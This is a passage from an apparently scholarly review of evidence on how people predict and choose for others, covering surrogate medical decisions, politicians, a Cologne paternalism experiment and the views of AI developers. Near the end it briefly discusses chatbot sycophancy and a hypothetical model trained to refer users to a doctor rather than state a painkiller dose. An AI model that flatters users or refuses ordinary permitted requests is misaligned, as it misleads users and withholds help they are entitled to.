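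The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, while a coin would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. If most people want the same thing, a guesser can do much better than a coin without knowing anything about the patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three authors, tested this with a rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The paper applied the rule to the scenarios in the earlier studies that gave enough detail, which were probably easier than average. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent, so knowing the patient gave the surrogates no measurable advantage.

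*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives the raw counts needed to compare the methods. In one scenario, patients chose between a drug to dissolve the clot and a procedure to remove it, and their surrogates predicted the choice. Only 19 of the 200 patients wanted the procedure.

| Method | Right about the 19 who wanted the procedure | Right about the 181 who didn't | Right in total |
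|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's prediction | 2 | 172 | 174 (87%) |
| Always guess "no" | 0 | 181 | 181 (90.5%) |
| Ask the patient | 19 | 181 | 200 (100%) |

Always guessing what most people want is right for seven more patients than the surrogates were. Asking the patient is right every time, but only because the researchers used the patient's own answer as the correct one. The most important difference, which doesn't show in the totals, concerns people who want something unusual. Guessing from the majority is wrong about all of them, and the surrogates barely did better, spotting 2 of the 19 and attributing the unusual wish to 9 people who didn't have it. A decider who never consults people can still serve those with common wishes fairly well. People with unusual wishes have to be able to speak up, and Christiano's interest in correcting the biases of others is strongest in their case.

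This is also why simple percentages overstate the surrogates' accuracy. Statisticians correct for lopsided answers with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the four scenarios in the stroke study, surrogates and patients agreed 76.5 per cent of the time, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, so the surrogates mostly knew what people in general would want.

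Some ethicists hope that computers can do better. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 surveying many people about their characteristics and treatment wishes, and using the results to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a first version of such a tool, built from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. Its developers trained one model on basic demographic facts, another on what a medical record would contain and a third on richer personal information. All three predicted more accurately than a person's partner whether that person would want resuscitation, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

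The best model may be only about five points more accurate than always guessing that someone wants resuscitation. In another analysis of Swiss data from the same survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, 65.2 per cent of respondents wanted resuscitation. If the two samples are alike, always guessing "yes" would be right about 65 per cent of the time. The partners did worse than the models, so they may hardly have beaten that guess either.

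Language models can instead predict a person's choices from their other answers. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports an average accuracy of 70.5 per cent for GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with 5 sample questions to 64 per cent with 10, then levelled off. Current models may well do better, but even this result supports the couples experiment, because more information about what people had chosen improved the predictions.

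Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's writings show what the patient wanted, the doctors can read them, and if they don't, a model trained on them will produce something plausible that comes at best from what similar people want. This seems right where the evidence is a clear statement, but less convincing where it is a thousand small remarks that no relative has time to read and in which a model might find a pattern. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which defends such tools, points out that often no treatment is medically best, so the choice has to depend on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. In those cases, the most common preference is weak evidence of what any one patient would want.

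### Politicians and their constituents

A politician often needs to know only the most common preference, which she can learn from polls, letters and public meetings, but she may still get it wrong. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, cites David Broockman and Christopher Skovron's "Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites" (2018) as evidence of a wide gap between what American officials think their constituents want and what those constituents actually want.

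Broockman and Skovron asked 3,765 politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. In 2014, state-level politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. The Republicans' error looks like projection, since they overestimated how much voters agreed with them. The Democrats' error doesn't, because projection would have led most of them to overestimate support for liberal policies instead.

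Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may have judged the public by the people who contacted them. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators, particularly Republican ones. A politician with no bias in her own favour could still err consistently in one direction this way, at the expense of people who don't contact her.

Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them, like American politicians, overestimated how conservative voters were. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians in those four countries were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, and that they misjudged their own party's voters too. This suggests that holding office teaches people little about what the public wants.

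Poor information misled officials in one of Epley's examples as well. American troops in Afghanistan spent about $2 million advertising a telephone number for reporting Taliban fighters, but hardly anyone called. The officers assumed that people didn't know the number or didn't want to inform. When they finally asked, they learned that the Taliban shut down the mobile phone towers before coming into town. The officers were wrong because they didn't know about the towers, not because they were projecting or giving their own interests extra weight, so good faith alone wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

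Eyal and colleagues think perspective taking might help a politician by reminding her to use what she already knows about citizens before she proposes a policy, but they don't expect it to make that knowledge more accurate.

### Wanting, benefiting and deciding

In all these studies, a guess is correct if it matches what the other person reports wanting, but people can want things that are bad for them. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to leave hospital after resuscitation outside hospital, and people who overestimated it were more likely to want to be resuscitated. A doctor who knows the odds might be right that some of them would be better off without it, but her prediction that they would refuse would still count as wrong.

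The results therefore support the own-interest premise only in part. People are the best source on what they want, but someone else may know more about the facts those wishes are based on. The patient still knows better than others how much a few more months in a hospital bed would be worth to him.

Surrogates don't always try to predict what the patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Five wouldn't have used a computer prediction, because they had decided by what they thought was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. The other 21 liked the idea, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine what happened.

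So a person can learn accurately what someone else wants and still make the decision for them. In the couples experiment, the person who asked the questions still filled in the form. When the Pentagon was considering whether to let gay and lesbian soldiers serve openly, Epley recounts, it surveyed 115,052 soldiers, and 70 per cent expected the change to have no effect or a good one. A group of 1,167 retired officers had imagined the soldiers' reactions and predicted serious damage. A year after the change, a study by the Palm Center, an independent research institute, called it a "non-event". The survey had predicted the outcome better than the officers had, and the defence secretary, Robert Gates, followed it, but the soldiers had no power to make him do so.

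## Choosing for others in a laboratory: the Choice Architect experiment

The partners, relatives and politicians in those studies predicted what other people wanted. The experiment in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) comes closer to making rules. Participants called Choice Architects decided what strangers, called Choosers, could have. The researchers also recorded what the architects wanted for themselves, what the architects thought Choosers would pick, and what people from the same pool actually picked. A test of the projection premise needs all of these. The architects had no money to gain from their decisions about Choosers, so greed is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

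### What the architects could do

In the summer of 2018, 303 architects came to a university laboratory in Cologne for sessions of about 90 minutes. Each saw several menus of three options, and each option combined a payment that day with a payment six months later. On one menu the options were €15 later and nothing now, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. A Chooser could get more money now only by accepting less overall. The architect decided whether the Chooser could have each option, and she had to leave him at least one.

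She could also advise the Chooser by writing him a message or by putting a red asterisk next to an option to warn him against it. Without a way to give advice, an architect might have removed an option just to express an opinion. An architect who could warn the Chooser and still removed the option presumably didn't trust him to choose well even after hearing her advice.

The Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and received the available option he had ranked highest. So the architect could only change which option he got, and couldn't save him effort or spare him temptation.

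Most architects received €12.50 for attending and finishing. They earned more from one of four tasks picked at random: choices they had made for themselves online a few days earlier, similar choices in the laboratory, an attention test, or predictions of what other people would choose. There was a one-in-four chance that the researchers would apply one of an architect's decisions to a real Chooser. The 124 Choosers took part later.

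### What they removed

The most patient option on every menu was €15 later and nothing now. Architects removed it only 5 per cent of the time. They removed the other options more often, especially the least patient one.

| Middle option | Withheld | Least patient option | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 now, €12 later | 8% | €4 now, €2 later | 39% |
| €3 now, €10 later | 9% | €5 now, €1 later | 32% |
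| €3 now, €9 later | 14% | €6 now, €1 later | 24% |
| €2 now, €9 later | 15% | €4 now, €2 later | 31% |

Architects were about 3 percentage points more likely to remove an impatient option for each euro it cost the Chooser overall.

Architects removed nothing in about 60 per cent of their decisions, but most of them intervened at some point. Only 38 per cent left every option in place in all four rounds of the main condition. Another 45 per cent removed options at least once, and always in a way that enforced a minimum level of patience.

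Economists often justify such limits by saying that people are too tempted by immediate money. To test whether architects thought this way, the researchers removed the temptation on some menus by delaying all payments by a week. Architects chose more patiently for themselves when payments were delayed, but they removed options for others at least as often as before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

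### Whether they meant to help

The researchers asked architects whether the options they had left for the Chooser were better or worse for him or her than the full menu. When architects had removed something, they called the smaller set better 65 per cent of the time and worse about 26 per cent. At the end, one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Most architects also gave another Chooser an extra euro when it cost them nothing.

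In a stricter test, architects chose between giving the Chooser the full menu and giving him the smaller one with his pay raised or lowered by up to €1. An architect who thinks the smaller menu is good for the Chooser should be willing to cut the Chooser's pay a little to give it to him. On average, architects judged their restrictions to be worth only about 5 cents to the Chooser. The task was complicated, which may have made the answers noisy, but the figure suggests that many architects thought they were doing the Chooser a small favour.

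People may also remove options because they like being in charge or want something to do. To check this, the researchers replaced the later payment with tokens that the Chooser could exchange for euros the same day. Each token was worth nothing, 50 cents or €1, and only the Chooser knew which, so architects had no reason to disapprove of his preferences. They removed something in 23 per cent of these decisions, compared with 40 per cent in the main condition. They removed something and called the removal helpful in 12 per cent, compared with 26 per cent. Disapproval of impatience therefore explains much of what architects did, but removals were still more than half as common without it. Some of the remaining removals were probably attempts to prevent accidents, and others may have been careless.

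There is fairly strong evidence that most architects had good intentions. The evidence is weak for a minority, who removed options while saying that this made the Chooser worse off.

### Projecting mistakes and projecting ideals

A Choice Architect who knows almost nothing about a Chooser may use herself as a guide, and she can do this in two ways that lead to opposite rules. Ambuehl and colleagues built a small model to distinguish the two.

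Suppose options run along a scale of patience. Let *u* be the option that would be best for the Chooser in the architect's opinion, and *c* the one he would pick. His mistake is *m* = *u* − *c*. The architect can set a minimum, *r*, and anyone who would have picked less gets *r* instead. If 8 would be best for a Chooser and he would pick 5, a minimum of 7 leaves him one point short of his ideal instead of three. But if 5 is best for another Chooser and he would pick it, the same minimum moves him two points away from his ideal. The architect has to weigh these cases against each other. She should set a higher minimum if she thinks people's ideals are higher on the scale or their mistakes are bigger.

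A "mistakes-projective" architect assumes that others slip up as she does, so the more she overspends and regrets it, the stricter the limit she will set for others. Impatient architects should therefore be stricter than patient ones. An "ideals-projective" architect assumes that others have her ideals, or ought to have them, so patient architects should be stricter. If architects don't reason from themselves, their own patience should make no difference. These predictions assume that people with more patient ideals don't also tend to make much bigger mistakes.

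The researchers measured patience online, three to six days before the laboratory session, by asking architects to choose between sums such as €8 on the day of the session and €10 one to six months later. They used a different format from the laboratory menus so that architects wouldn't copy their earlier answers.

More patient architects set stricter limits. Among architects who ever removed anything, the average limit on what Choosers could take immediately was about €3.10, and the most patient architects set it about €1.04 lower than the least patient did. Including the architects who never intervened reduced the difference to €0.61. These results fit ideals projection and contradict mistakes projection.

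The architects who never removed an option were no more objective than the others. In a later task, every architect had to pick a single option for a Chooser. The most patient architects gave him about €1.60 less immediately than the least patient did, and the difference was almost the same whether or not the researchers included those who had never intervened. One of the non-interveners explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." Respect for freedom kept their opinions from affecting the Chooser, but this works only when people can be left free to choose, which isn't possible when someone has to set a single speed limit for a street.

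It is less clear that the projection premise describes what the architects did, because the definition of ideals projection covers two kinds of architect. One thinks that other people want what she wants, which fits the premise exactly. The other knows that they don't and thinks they should, so she is confident in her own values but hasn't misread anyone.

### The false consensus effect

The researchers asked architects to predict how ten earlier participants had chosen from the full menus. Architects could earn €10, minus €1 for each person they put in the wrong place. In line with the false consensus effect, the least patient architects predicted that Choosers would take about €1.30 more now than the most patient architects predicted.

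The term "false consensus effect" comes from Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice, and asked what percentage of their peers would choose each option and what they would do themselves. In one story, a supermarket films a shopper praising it and asks to use the film in an advertisement. Students who would agree estimated that 76 per cent of their peers would too, while students who would refuse estimated that 57 per cent would agree. The actual figure was 66 per cent, so the two groups overestimated how many of their peers shared their choice by 10 and 9 points respectively.

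In another story, a class votes on whether to write papers individually or in groups of three. Here 80 per cent of the students preferred individual papers, but they guessed that only 67 per cent of their peers would. The 20 per cent who preferred group papers guessed that 54 per cent would. The majority's underestimate is consistent with the effect because Ross and colleagues defined it as a relative one, in which people who make a choice estimate that it is more common than other people do. The students also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who would choose differently from them, which fits naive realism.

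Something similar may have happened in Cologne. When the participants chose for themselves from the same menus, 78 per cent took the most patient option and only 8 per cent the least patient. By a rough calculation, they took about €0.70 immediately on average, while architects expected them to take about €1.50. The most patient architects were nearly right, expecting roughly €0.80, and the least patient expected about €2.10. These figures are not exact, because the method of collecting predictions tends to spread guesses too evenly across the options. But in a population of mostly patient people, patient architects could predict well just by assuming that everyone was like them.

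Architects were worse at predicting the choices of the few people who wanted something unusual. Patient architects removed more options than the others did, and the share of people affected by their restrictions was about 4 percentage points higher, but they hadn't expected to affect more people. Among architects who ever intervened, 30 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Part of this may come from the method, since architects predicted the choices of ten people and so couldn't predict that 8 per cent would choose an option. Even so, the result matches that for the stroke patients and their relatives, where guesses based on what most people want failed the people who wanted something else.

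Architects' beliefs about what Choosers would pick also help show whether the architects were projecting or just imposing their values. Among those who intervened, an architect's limits followed these beliefs more closely than they followed her own patience. This suggests that a good part of the effect was projection in Christiano's sense.

### What information changed

Architects did pay attention to what Choosers told them. In one part of the experiment, they made rules for Choosers who had said whether they were patient or impatient, and whether they were happy with this or often regretted their decisions. Architects let an impatient Chooser take about €0.31 more now if he was happy with his impatience than if he regretted it. They let a patient Chooser take about €0.40 more now if he thought he might be giving up too much in the present. So Architects were trying to serve the Choosers'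 goals as well as their own ideals.

However, the information didn't reduce projection. Choosers' descriptions of themselves shifted everybody's rules, but under all four descriptions, patient architects were still stricter than impatient ones by about the same amount as before. This suggests that consulting people may not be enough to correct a value-setter's bias. But the descriptions were short and vague, so architects may have interpreted them according to their own ideas of what counts as patient.

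The researchers also let another 100 architects click a button on each menu to see how 100 earlier Choosers had chosen. The information was free, but about 40 per cent of the architects who removed options never looked at it, and the rest looked in fewer than half of the rounds. The link between an architect's patience and her restrictions was much weaker in this group, although the difference could be due to chance. Beliefs about Choosers were about as biased as before. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that information of this kind doesn't correct projection. A more cautious reading is that nobody yet knows how well it works on people who look at it.

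### Respect for informed choices

An architect might remove an option because she thinks the Chooser doesn't understand it, and if so she should stop removing it once he does. Grossmann (2024) tested this in *Knowledge and Freedom* with a Chooser who had to pick between a sure €15 and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The architects knew the odds. In the first experiment, with 300 students in Cologne, the Chooser saw between zero and a thousand practice draws, or learned the exact odds. The more he knew, the less often architects intervened. In the second, with 600 students, 22 per cent of architects chose for him when he knew nothing about the odds, and about 8 per cent when he knew them exactly.

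Many architects also kept their own preferences in the background. Grossmann describes an architect's view of how good an option *z* is for the Chooser as

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z)

where U(z) is 1 if the architect herself prefers *z* and 0 if not, V(z) is the same for the Chooser, and φ is the weight she puts on her own preference. The estimated φ was about one-third. An architect with this weight who knows that the Chooser wants the lottery gives him the lottery even if she would take the sure money, because the lottery scores two-thirds and the sure money one-third. The model also predicts that she will leave a well-informed Chooser alone, since intervening pays off for her only when φ is at least a half.

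The same modest weight matters much more when she doesn't know what he wants. Suppose she believes a share *q* of people have her preference. If she has to choose for him, her own favourite scores φ + (1 − φ)*q* and the other option scores (1 − φ)(1 − *q*). With φ at one-third, she picks her own favourite unless she thinks fewer than a quarter of people share it. The false consensus effect strengthens this bias towards her own favourite by raising *q*. In the second experiment, architects who preferred the sure money thought 76 per cent of people would choose it, while those who preferred the lottery thought 60 per cent would.

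Real architects' choices did not fit the formula neatly. Even when they were told what a Chooser would have wanted if he had known the odds, their own preference influenced their choice about as much as his did. Architects also imposed the sure money 80 per cent of the time when they and the Chooser both preferred it, but imposed the lottery only 52 per cent of the time when both preferred that. Grossmann suggests that some options seem right to people regardless of taste, perhaps because nobody will regret them. Architects who think this way are neither projecting their own preference nor following the Chooser's.

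About 80 per cent of architects gave the Chooser the odds when they could. But those who thought that not knowing the odds would steer him towards the option they preferred were 13 percentage points less likely to tell him. This is a small piece of evidence against the sincerity premise, because some architects seem to have withheld the odds to influence his choice.

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, found similar respect for freedom among more than 14,000 Americans. Participants learned that someone was about to choose a gamble over a sure $4 because he had misunderstood the odds, and that he would prefer the $4 if he understood them. About 85 per cent were willing to correct his mistake when they could only inform him. About a third were willing to take the choice away when that was the only way to help. When they had to pick for him, about 70 per cent gave him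 the $4. The other 30 per cent gave him the gamble, although they knew he would prefer the $4 if he understood the odds.

### Choosing for others at one's own expense

None of these architects gave up anything for the people they chose for. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) made choosing for someone else costly. Their 267 American participants first found a lottery and a sure sum that they valued equally for themselves. They then said how much of their own money they would give up to give a stranger the sure sum, and how much to give the stranger the lottery. Someone who would give up $6 for the stranger's sure sum and $4 for the stranger's lottery is more cautious for the stranger than for herself. The researchers also made the same comparison between payments now and payments later.

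Participants most often chose more cautiously and more impatiently for the stranger than for themselves. Simple projection would predict the same choices for both, but this pattern does not rule out some projection. If everybody chose one step more cautiously for strangers than for themselves, the most cautious people would still choose the most cautiously for others, which is the kind of link Ambuehl and colleagues found. A general lean towards giving others safe money soon is hard to reconcile with architects who enforced patience, although the tasks were quite different.

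Agranov and colleagues also asked the usual question, where choosing for the stranger costs nothing. The answers were less consistent and didn't reveal many of the selfish participants. Unselfish participants also chose differently when their choice cost them something. So the Cologne experiment is a clean test of sincere judgment, but it probably makes value-setters who have a stake in their rules look better than they are.

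### From six-month payments to public rules

The amounts in these experiments are small, and most of the participants were students. It is also hard to say the architects were wrong. Someone who gives up €15 in six months for €4 now and €2 later is making a poor bargain by almost any standard, unless he badly needs €4 today. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions made Choosers better off. They show only that architects' rules depended on their own tastes and on mistaken beliefs, which is a problem whether or not the restrictions helped.

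To connect the laboratory with real policies, the researchers asked 403 participants about limits on short-term loans in Germany and about Swiss taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks, which German residents would mostly not pay. Participants who had been stricter with Choosers were more supportive of these measures. Smokers were less supportive of the tobacco tax, frequent binge drinkers of the alcohol tax, and people with more credit card debt of the loan limits. If participants had been projecting their own mistakes onto others, frequent binge drinkers should have been more supportive of the alcohol tax. These differences could partly reflect what people knew about health, or concern about the harm that drinkers do to others.

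This pattern matters for Christiano because it explains how sincere rulers could end up favouring themselves. The patient architect's minimum would not constrain her, since she would have chosen that way anyway, and a light drinker loses little from an alcohol tax. A rule modelled on the rule-maker's own ideals burdens people who differ from her, even if she gains nothing by it and wants only to help. On average, though, the limits set by the most and least patient architects differed only modestly, and many architects did not impose their ideals at all.

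Projection probably causes larger errors in public life than in the laboratory. Architects and Choosers came from the same pool of students, and the architects knew it, so "people like me" was a reasonable guess. A value-setter whose users or citizens live very differently from her would have less excuse for making it. On the other hand, public officials have colleagues, critics and time to think, and nobody has yet run the experiment on them, though Ambuehl and colleagues hope to repeat it with doctors and policy makers. The most worrying result for a conscientious value-setter may be that 40 per cent of the intervening architects never clicked the button, and the Choosers had no way to make them look.

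## AI developers: what has been measured and what has not

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one on the Cologne architects with the staff of AI companies, who make rules for millions of people rather than for one stranger at a time. Researchers have mostly taken the easier approach of asking people who work on AI and members of the public the same questions and comparing their answers. This helps to show whether developers have typical opinions, but much less about whether they judge other people badly.

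### From a staff decision to a system's behaviour

A language model first learns to write fluently by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text from the web. In later training, its developers decide how it should treat users. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) breaks this training into steps. Developers choose objectives, such as being helpful or refusing illegal requests. They write instructions for human raters, who compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and they may discard some of the ratings. Then they adjust the model to give more answers like those the raters preferred, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies increasingly replace some of the raters with a model that follows a list of written principles.

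Suppose a staff member has to decide whether the system should state the dose or refer the person to a doctor when someone asks how much of a painkiller they can take. If she prefers the referral, she can write a principle in favour of it, put it in the raters' instructions, or throw out ratings that favoured stating the dose. Any of these could produce the same behaviour, and the user would not know that anyone had chosen it. If her own doctor answers messages within the hour, she may think it is little trouble for other people to ask theirs.

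Chalkidis reviewed the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explained what should happen when these conflict, as they do in the painkiller case. It was often unclear who had chosen the objectives. The documents go up to 2025 and companies don't publish everything, so staff may decide more carefully than outsiders can see. But under Christiano's principle of public equality, people should be able to find out how they are treated, and in this case they mostly can't.

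### Three separate claims

People who worry about developers' values may have any of three concerns. The first is that developers differ from the public. For example, the staff member would rather be sent to a doctor, while most users would rather have the dose. The second is that developers mispredict the public, as she does if she believes most users share her preference. The third is that developers misjudge other people's interests while believing themselves impartial, as she does if she gives too little weight to what happens to a user who has no doctor but thinks she has weighed everyone's interests fairly.

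A difference of opinion, misprediction and misjudgment could each occur without the others. A developer might know that her taste is unusual and write the rule to suit the users. She might also share the majority's taste and still be wrong about a group she has never met. Christiano's argument depends on the claim about misjudgment, and misprediction is one possible cause of it. A difference of opinion is only a reason to look for the other two.

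### How far developers differ from the public

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on copyrighted work without the owner's explicit consent. Of the practitioners, 31 per cent were in favour, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Most practitioners (64 per cent) were against it.

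A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the respondents were volunteers. Loakman and Lin recruited them through university mailing lists, industry contacts and social media, and most lived in Europe. Only 33 of the original respondents worked on AI in industry. The public volunteers also seem to have been unusually hostile to AI, since 83 per cent thought it was currently bad for society.

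In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues found a much smaller gap. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers from around the world who had written papers on AI, and compared them with earlier surveys of the British public. Among researchers, 47 per cent in universities and 43 per cent in industry wanted companies to train only on work whose creator had given explicit permission, compared with 37 per cent of the public, so the researchers look stricter on this question. But Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that 25 per cent of industry researchers would allow training on anything publicly available, compared with 20 per cent of the public.

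Even these differences arise partly because a quarter of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5 per cent of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap nearly disappears. Roughly 49 per cent of the public, 49 per cent of university researchers and 45 per cent of industry researchers would require permission, and about 27 per cent of the public and 26 per cent of industry researchers would allow anything.

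Loakman and Lin asked their question later and worded it differently, so opinion may have hardened in the meantime, or the word "copyrighted" may have affected the answers. Their figures are good evidence that some practitioners and some members of the public disagree sharply, but poor evidence of how much the two groups differ overall.

The surveys' results are more consistent on optimism. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults about AI systems that might one day have experiences, such as pleasure or pain. In this survey too, the researchers were less inclined than the public to restrict the technology.

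| Opinion | AI researchers or practitioners | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI's impact on society today is negative | 46% | 83% | Loakman and Lin |
| Developers should never choose to build AI systems that have experiences | 17% | 41% | Dreksler and colleagues |
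| Governments should regulate such systems now | 41% | 66% | Dreksler and colleagues |

In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of more than 5,000 American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. Loakman and Lin report that the experts were more hopeful about what AI would do for medical care, education and the economy. But O'Donovan and colleagues point out that both groups wanted more regulation. The podcast host Rob Wiblin sums up such data by saying that nobody trusts either the government or companies to regulate AI.

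The researchers and the British public also picked the same three main harms in O'Donovan's survey: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

The gap between experts and the public also depends on what AI would be doing. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports how 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 things AI might do within ten years. Experts gave an AI that can optimise itself an average value of +29 per cent, and the public gave it −10 per cent. But both groups disliked an AI that controls what and how people learn (experts gave it −12 per cent and the public −17 per cent).

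Hiring people from under-represented groups may not close such gaps. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. On the list, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires had views closer to the public's, but women and people of colour often disagreed with their counterparts in the public. This is suggestive at best, because the researchers took the influential people's views from magazine interviews, and some were artists or political advisers. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that influential figures call for regulation to distract from their interest in making money, but interviews can't establish that motive.

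Most of these surveys have two limits. They sampled people who study or build AI, hardly any of whom decide how a particular system behaves. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The surveys' questions were also mainly about AI as a technology. Someone can be very hopeful about AI in medicine and still be right about what users asking about painkillers need.

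Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about reasons for adjusting AI output. People in both countries strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety. They were more cautious, especially in Germany, about adjustments to reduce bias or to show the world as it ought to be. The survey did not include developers, so it can't show whether they would have answered differently or guessed the public's answers correctly.

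### Predicting what the public thinks

There seems to be no published study in which researchers asked the staff who set an AI system's values to predict what users or the public wanted, and then checked the predictions. The closest is a small part of the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, who asked some respondents for the probability that an AI system with experiences would exist by 2034, and then had them guess the median (middle) answer among AI researchers and among the public.

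| Who guessed | Whose median they guessed | Their median guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | the public | 50% | 30% |
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 50% | 25% |
| The public | the public | 40% | 30% |
| The public | AI researchers | 50% | 25% |

The researchers overestimated how much the public expected such systems, by 20 percentage points, and they overestimated their own colleagues' expectations by even more. The public also overestimated how much other people expected such systems. So there is no sign here that researchers have special difficulty understanding outsiders.

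The researchers weren't simply assuming that the public thought as they did, either. Their own median was 25 per cent, so that assumption would have put them only 5 points out. There could still be a false consensus effect that the group figures don't show, if researchers with higher forecasts of their own also guessed higher for the public.

The result depends on how the question was asked. Another set of respondents named the year by which such a system would be 50 per cent likely. The typical researcher correctly guessed their colleagues' median, 2050, but guessed 2040 for the public, whose median was also 2050. Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the errors come from the question or from something about the topic. Respondents were also guessing what people believed about a strange future technology, which isn't the same as guessing what people want from a system they use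 every day.

A company may also serve its users' wishes well even if its staff predict them badly, because it can observe what users like. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether people want chatbots that flatter or agree with them more. Participants who talked to a more sycophantic version liked it, if anything, slightly less than the ordinary one. Participants also found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable than OpenAI's older 4o. The differences were small, but the paper describes the results as consistent with companies already matching the level of sycophancy that users prefer.

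That is evidence against the idea that developers are badly out of touch, although it concerns only one trait. The comparison can't show whether users would have preferred even less flattery, and it measures what people enjoyed in a conversation, which may differ from what was good for them.

### Misjudging people while feeling impartial

The claim that matters most to Christiano has the least evidence. Nobody appears to have given the staff of AI companies the bias blind spot scale, asked them to compare their own bias with their colleagues', or asked them to weigh the same harm to themselves and to a user.

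The closest available evidence is about AI researchers' opinions of the public's competence. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on O'Donovan's survey, describes researchers as tending to have a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they attribute public mistrust to ignorance. Many agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand those risks. Researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much. Researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream", after the main decisions about the technology, rather than "upstream".

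The researchers may be right, though this looks a little like naive realism. Most people do know less about how AI works than someone with a doctorate in it, and saying so isn't a bias. But it would be a mistake to infer that people who don't know how a model works can't know what it does to them. Modhvadia, who worked on a British survey of public attitudes, told Communications of the ACM that the public understands what AI might mean for society and has nuanced views that don't depend on technical knowledge. The user with no doctor doesn't need to know anything about training to know how a refusal hurts her.

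When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, 5 per cent named people's poor understanding of it and 0.1 per cent named the public's lack of involvement. But a researcher who named cybercrime, for example, may also care about public involvement.

Other answers suggest that researchers don't think their field is above suspicion. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. These answers are to their credit, but they don't rule out a blind spot, because a researcher can distrust the industry without distrusting her own judgment.

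### Whether the general findings carry over

The general experiments are a reasonable starting point for judging bias in AI developers, since expertise gave doctors and forensic scientists little protection from the blind spot. Developers also deal with small, hard-to-see harms, where people seem most likely to favour themselves, and they may differ more from their users than the students in Cologne did from one another. These points apply even without commercial pressure, which is a separate source of bias.

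The main reason for caution is that developers get far more feedback than anyone in those experiments did. An AI company can compare two versions of a system within days, while a politician may wait years for an election. But the feedback has gaps. An illustrator whose pictures were used in training may never use the system, and so never rate it. Raters, unlike ordinary users, follow the company's instructions. If a staff member writes in those instructions that referring someone to a doctor is the better answer, the ratings will favour referrals, and she may take this as evidence that she was right.

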